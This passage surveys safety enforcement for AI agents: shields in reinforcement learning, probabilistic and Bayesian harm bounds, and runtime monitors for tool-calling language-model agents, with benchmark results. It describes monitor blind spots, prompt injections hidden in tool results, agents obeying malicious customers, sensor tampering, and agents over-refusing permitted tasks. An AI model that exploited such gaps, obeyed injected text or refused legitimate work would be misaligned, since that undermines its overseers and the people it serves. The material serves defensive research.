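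| Asta and Avni, known probabilities | the highest probability of success | the same, and the probabilities are right | still certain to beat the same strategies if only the probabilities are wrong |
| Krishna and colleagues | convergence to the best prepared strategy | what the environment fulfils doesn't depend on the agent, and delays are bounded | the play stays where the agent could still win |
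| Chinchali and colleagues | convergence to the true intent | the true intent model is a candidate and probes can separate it | confidence in a wrong model is possible |
| Li and colleagues | the highest probability of success by deception | the model of the opponent's inference and actions is right | a warning, if enough observations come in |

The first method gives the strongest assurance but the least protection if the agent's model of the opponent is wrong. In the game with the detour, an opponent could reply like Blue at v1 and then like Red at v3, which would send the agent to s and make it lose. Until that losing move, the agent would not discover that its model was wrong.

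To cover unlisted behaviour, a designer could add "any behaviour at all" to the set of candidates, but the agent would then have to beat that candidate too, which turns the game back into one against a pure adversary. If the candidates have probabilities, the designer can instead reserve some probability for unlisted behaviour. If that probability is 2% and the agent has a strategy that beats every listed candidate, it succeeds with probability at least 98%. This bound is only as reliable as the 2% estimate, which someone has to make without a description of the behaviour it covers.

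Krishna and colleagues' method has a better fallback because every strategy in the library keeps the play inside the winning region for the original GR(1) goal. If the environment turns out to be adversarial, the agent can stop mixing strategies and switch to an ordinary winning strategy. The mixture may not fulfil the goal against an adversary, which could fulfil every assumption at growing intervals while the monitors keep giving wrong results about which ones hold. Someone also has to decide when to switch, and no finite observation can prove that the delays are unbounded.

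In Chinchali and colleagues' method, the fallback couldn't rely on the belief. They recommend a conservative strategy when the data differ greatly from every learned model. The robot could detect this by checking how improbable the observations are under even the best-fitting model. Their experiments don't include this fallback.

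## Enforcing safety properties while an agent runs

The methods so far produce a strategy that determines every move the agent makes, so a proof about the strategy is also a proof about the agent. Many agents instead choose their moves with an unverified neural network. A designer can still guarantee a safety property such as □¬h (h never holds) by placing a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield blocks any action after which the property could no longer be guaranteed and allows all others.

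### From a winning region to a shield

A shield for □¬h comes from the game in which the agent tries to avoid h forever. In each position, the shield permits the actions that keep the play inside the agent's winning region and blocks the rest. In the pedestrian crossing, the traffic can move the token from the road v1 to the collision h, so the winning region consists of the near kerb v0, the footbridge v2 and the far kerb g. The shield therefore blocks the move from v0 to v1 but permits the move from v0 to v2 and both moves from v2.

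Closing the footbridge entrance deletes the edge from v0 to v2. This removes v0 from the winning region, so no shield exists for an agent that starts there. A shield still exists for an agent that starts on the footbridge, at v2. The winning region is now {v2, g}, so the shield has to block the step from v2 back to v0, which was harmless while the entrance was open.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to machine learning by adapting an earlier proposal for ordinary reactive systems. It gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, while nothing has gone wrong yet. Solving the game finds the last point at which braking still works. For rules that depend on the past, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", the game is played on the product with an automaton,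 and the shield tracks the automaton's state.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one. Both work during training as well as afterwards, which matters because a learning agent tries actions whose effects it doesn't yet know.

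The guarantee holds however the agent learns and whatever it has learned, as long as the shield's finite model allows everything the real environment can do that is relevant to safety. The model can leave out everything else, so it is often much smaller than the world the agent acts in. But if it leaves out something relevant, such as cars that mount the kerb, the shield may permit a fatal move.

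### Why a shield can't make an agent arrive

The shield for the crossing permits the endless walk between v0 and v2 because no single step puts g out of reach. A shield can therefore guarantee □¬h but not ◇g.

A deadline changes this, because "reach g within four moves" is a safety property. The shield then has to track the number of moves left as well as the position. The agent can reach v2 with three moves left, return to v0 with two left, and reach v2 again with one left. The shield then blocks the move back to v0, leaving only the move to g. No deadline helps if the environment can delay the agent indefinitely.

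If the footbridge has a cost of 2 and the road a cost of 1, a shield that keeps the agent off the road also doubles the cost of every crossing, even when no car is near.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, even if the chance is one in a billion. If every available action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaced the game with a Markov decision process and blocked only actions whose risk was too high. In Pac-Man and a service-robot task, agents with such a shield needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes.

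These shields usually compare each action with the safest one available. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which the safest policy fails 10% of the time and the threshold is ½, so the shield permits any action after which the agent can keep its risk of failure to at most 20%. The example compares probabilities of failure, but the accompanying definition compares probabilities of staying safe. Under that definition, the agent would need only half of the safest policy's 90% chance of staying safe, or 45%, so the shield would permit a risk of up to 55%. A designer needs to know which comparison the shield makes before setting the threshold.

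Neither version limits the total risk. Suppose an agent makes ten choices, each between an action with a 1% risk and a faster one with a 2% risk, and the designer wants a total risk of at most 10%. Always taking the safer action gives a total of 9.6%. The faster action at most doubles the remaining risk, so a shield with a threshold of ½ permits it every time, and the total can reach 18.3%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. In essentially their example, a fair coin sends a robot to a left or a right room. Each room has a safe exit and a shortcut that always ends in disaster, and the permitted risk is 50%. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one room stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both is certain to fail. In either room, the shield can't observe what the robot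 would have done in the other. If it permits both shortcuts, it isn't safe, and if it blocks either, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit.

A designer therefore has to give something up. Heck and colleagues compare three options:

- A *pessimistic* shield uses the worst case for everything off the observed path. It is safe, but in their tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield.
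- An *optimistic* shield uses the best case and keeps account of the risk the agent has already taken. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker.
- A *saturated* shield settles the matter in advance, for example by permitting the shortcut on the left and blocking it on the right. It is safe, and it can't permit any further policy without breaking the limit.

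They have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, but they build safe shields that approach one by adding permitted actions from a log of past behaviour. These shields were much more permissive than the other safe shields, but building them can require very large logs. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also guarantees a limit on total risk, but it requires a larger set of states and actions, which may slow learning.

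All of these methods need the transition probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Their program counts outcomes while the agent acts, computes an interval for each probability, and updates the shield from time to time. Suppose the interval for an action's risk runs from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and permits it.

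The robust choice can be self-perpetuating, since an agent that never takes an action collects no data about it. Collecting the data can also be harmful. Suppose an action causes harm 10% of the time, and the 99% confidence interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The upper end of the interval falls below 20% only after 265 trials, of which about 26 will have ended in harm.

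### A bound on harm from many models of the world

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces a known model with a countable set of theories about the world. Each theory gives a probability to every sequence of observations and, for each proposed action, a probability of harm. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the theories. The guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, because averaging the theories' predictions could underestimate the risk: the true theory may be one of the few that predict harm.

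To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by posterior probability. Theory i stays in the set if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of all the theories ranked at or above it. Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ × P(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory i) among the plausible theories.

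The guardrail rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit. The proof takes three steps:

1. When the data come from the true theory, the ratio of a rival theory's probability for the data to the true theory's probability is at most 1 on average. It follows that the expected value of 1/(posterior of the true theory) never rises above its starting value, 1/P(i\*).
2. A positive quantity that never rises in expectation has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × P(i\*).
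3. That is more than α, and the posteriors add up to 1, so the true theory always stays in the plausible set. The highest prediction in the set is then at least as high as its own.

The bound assumes that the true theory is in the set with a positive prior, that someone can put a lower limit on that prior to choose α, and that the program computes the posteriors exactly. It doesn't require the observations to be independent. If they are independent and identically distributed, a simpler bound holds from some point on, but the agent can't tell when it has reached that point.

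We can compare this method with shields using the crossing example. Suppose the road could be quiet (a 1% chance of collision per crossing, prior 0.6), busy (10%, prior 0.3) or dangerous (50%, prior 0.1), and the agent has watched other pedestrians cross safely. The limit on risk is 5% and δ is 0.05. Any of the three theories could be true, so α must be below δ times the smallest prior, which is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and we set it to 0.004.

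| Method | After 10 safe crossings | After 51 safe crossings |
|---|---|---|
| shield from the safety game | blocks the road | blocks the road |
| probabilistic shield that has the true probability | permits it only if the road is quiet | the same |
| average over the posterior | permits it (estimated risk 2.5%) | permits it (1.0%) |
| bound from the plausible theories | rejects it (10%) | permits it (1%) |

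After ten safe crossings, "dangerous" is no longer plausible, but "busy" still has a posterior of 16%. It takes 51 safe crossings to push that below α. On a busy road, ten pedestrians in a row cross safely 35% of the time, and the average would then let the agent take a 10% risk. The probability that 51 in a row cross a busy road safely is under 0.5%.

The limit applies to each action separately, as with the simpler probabilistic shields. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of harm, together have about a 93% chance of causing harm.

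An experiment tested the guardrail on a gambling problem with ten options. An option "exploded" and ended the episode if it paid out more than a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. For values in between, it did about as well as the average over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the bound in practice, although only the bound comes with a proof.

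The method also partly addresses the problem of labels that an agent can influence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, no observation can tell the two theories apart, so for small enough α both very probably stay plausible. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the records would favour the wrong theory.

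### Temporal rules for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by calling software tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. A monitor can treat the list of calls as a finite trace and check temporal rules against it. Four recent systems do this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Agent-C. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, June), the contract-based ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues, September) and MENTOR (Anand and colleagues, October) followed in 2026.

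| System | What counts as an event | Rules | How it checks a step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | a tool call with its arguments, its output and the tool's state beforehand | one call before or after another, sequences, conditions on every call or on some call | a solver looks for a way to complete the trace within the rules | 44% per task |
| VIGIL | an action with named arguments, success or failure, and part of the output | bans, prerequisites, follow-ups, final states, intervals | a solver tests the recorded facts against each rule | 4.38 s per run |
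| ContrAgent | an agent action with its result and running counts | LTLf formulas, split into assumptions and guarantees | it updates what remains of each formula | 0.135 s per task |
| MENTOR | a tool call and its labelled result | LTLf formulas and constraints on arguments | it looks up the current position in a game solved beforehand | negligible |

One of Agent-C's rules for a shop allows the agent to open an order only after a successful identity check shows that the customer owns it. When the model starts to write a call that would break a rule, Agent-C discards that part of the text and has the model try again. With commercial models that don't expose the probabilities of their next words, Agent-C has to request the whole call again.

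Agent-C permits a call if *some* continuation satisfies the rules, whereas a shield from a game permits it only if the agent can force such a continuation. At the crossing, a check like Agent-C's would let the agent step into the road, because the traffic might let it pass. This difference doesn't matter for most rules about tool calls, since only the agent's own calls can break them. It matters when the agent takes on a duty that it may be unable to fulfil. For example, if opening a complaint obliges the agent to issue a refund later, and the refund requires an approval that the manager may refuse, Agent-C would still let the agent open the complaint.

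VIGIL can require two events to concern the same object. In one recorded run, an agent processing video from a car estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to mark moving objects. The rules required the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent validated the final file instead. Each call was acceptable by itself, but VIGIL detects the violation because no earlier validation refers to the estimate that the later step used. The solver's output identifies the step to block.

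A ContrAgent contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must provide. So if a policy service supplies invalid data, the report can attribute the failure to the service instead of the agent. An unfinished trace cannot violate a duty such as "after each refund, eventually send a confirmation", so ContrAgent reminds the agent of open duties at the end of the session and records a violation if they remain unfulfilled.

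MENTOR goes further and computes, for every position in its game, which calls are unsafe and which advance an open duty. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a booking is outstanding, up to a limit on the number of calls. With open models, it can intervene as the model writes, setting the probability of words that could only lead to an unsafe tool to zero and raising the probability of words that lead to a useful one. The increase grows each time the agent puts off the useful call.

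### Test results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Agents with Agent-C followed the rules in every run. Their soundness theorem guarantees this for the rules they encoded, so the number of tasks completed is more informative. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of shop tasks within the rules, up from 76.5%, and Qwen3-32B, a much weaker open model, completed 53.3%, up from 25.5%. In 17 shop scenarios with a malicious customer, Claude did what the customer wanted in 29% of cases without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

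VIGIL's main test used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. It caught 69 of these and raised 8 false alarms on the other 80. A language model that read the whole trace caught 48, with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec and Progent, which judge calls one at a time, caught 34 and 40 respectively. Because the runs were recordings, the test measured detection but not what an agent does after a call is blocked. The solver took 0.27 of VIGIL's 4.38 seconds. Most of the rest went to a language model that translated the written rules into VIGIL's format for each run. One false alarm arose when this model turned a rule about bulk changes to a calendar into a rule about any change.

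ContrAgent's main test had 280 customer-service tasks in seven domains. The procedures allowed some of these tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedures in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
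| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Written instructions made the agent refuse too much, and this got worse as the procedures grew longer. With ten or more constraints, the agent following written instructions completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent completed at least 77%. With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%.

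MENTOR's tests used a stricter measure, the probability that an agent completes a task correctly in all five runs. On four sets of tasks, MENTOR raised this probability for GPT-5.4 mini from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, and its rise from 23% to 26% on the shop tasks is well within the margin of error. Llama 3.1, a small open model, often failed to act on written advice, and the version of MENTOR that changes word probabilities worked better for it. Labelling the tool results cost at most 1.2 cents per task.

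These results look better than the overall picture in the August 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues. They found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study from the survey, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax".

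In their own tests, the newer systems largely avoid reducing agents' task performance, likely because they help the agent after blocking a call. Anand and colleagues saw agents under other guards keep retrying the same blocked call. However, each group chose its own benchmarks and mostly wrote its own rules, and nobody has run all four systems on the same tasks. The survey grades seven of the field's nine main claims at its lowest level of certainty because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

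### Tool calls, missing rules and the open world

A common objection is that tool calls are only part of what an agent does. MENTOR, for example, can't stop an agent from misleading a customer in conversation. Xiao and colleagues reply that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls, and that irreversible harm arises there. In their tests on recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails and other tool results, ContrAgent reduced the success rate against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. But across all the models tested, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious call. Some merely distracted the agent, and others got it to write something in its reply.

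A single call can also hide many actions. VIGIL missed one violation because the trace contained only the call to a script, which created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. Li and colleagues suggest closer monitoring of the system that runs the scripts. A designer could also forbid scripts that the monitor can't inspect, but then a programming agent could do little of its work.

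The rules may be incomplete. When VIGIL monitored 216 runs of published agent "skills" (packages of instructions and tools), it found 34 confirmed violations, some of which came from gaps in the instructions. For example, a set of NVIDIA skills had no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive processors. Monitoring can reveal such gaps, although usually after one has caused a problem. The alternative is to forbid everything the rules don't expressly allow. Progent worked roughly this way in VIGIL's main test and stopped 47 of the 80 harmless runs.

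The hardest objection to shielding is that nobody has a model of the open world from which to compute a shield. Rules about the order of an agent's own calls, such as "check the distance before booking", don't need such a model because they can be enforced with only a record of past calls. A rule about outcomes, such as "never cause a serious financial loss", is harder to enforce because it requires predicting what each call will lead to.

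In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue for building such predictions into AI systems from the start. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the proposal has three parts: a world model, which may be a probability distribution over hypotheses; a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable states; and a verifier, which checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The argument is that engineers already give quantitative guarantees for other safety-critical systems, and AI with human-level abilities or beyond would need them at least as much. Testing can't replace these guarantees, because finding no bad behaviour on the tested inputs gives no assurance about the rest.

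By 2026, researchers had built specifications and verifiers of this kind for narrow sets of tools, but they had not built the general world model. The Bayesian bound shows how a verifier could work without a single trusted model, but its only test had ten options and 1,024 possible reward rules. Bengio and colleagues list what a practical version still lacks, including a way to compute the posteriors for realistic theories, a way to turn the ordinary-language idea of "harm" into something with a probability, and protection against an agent that learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task.
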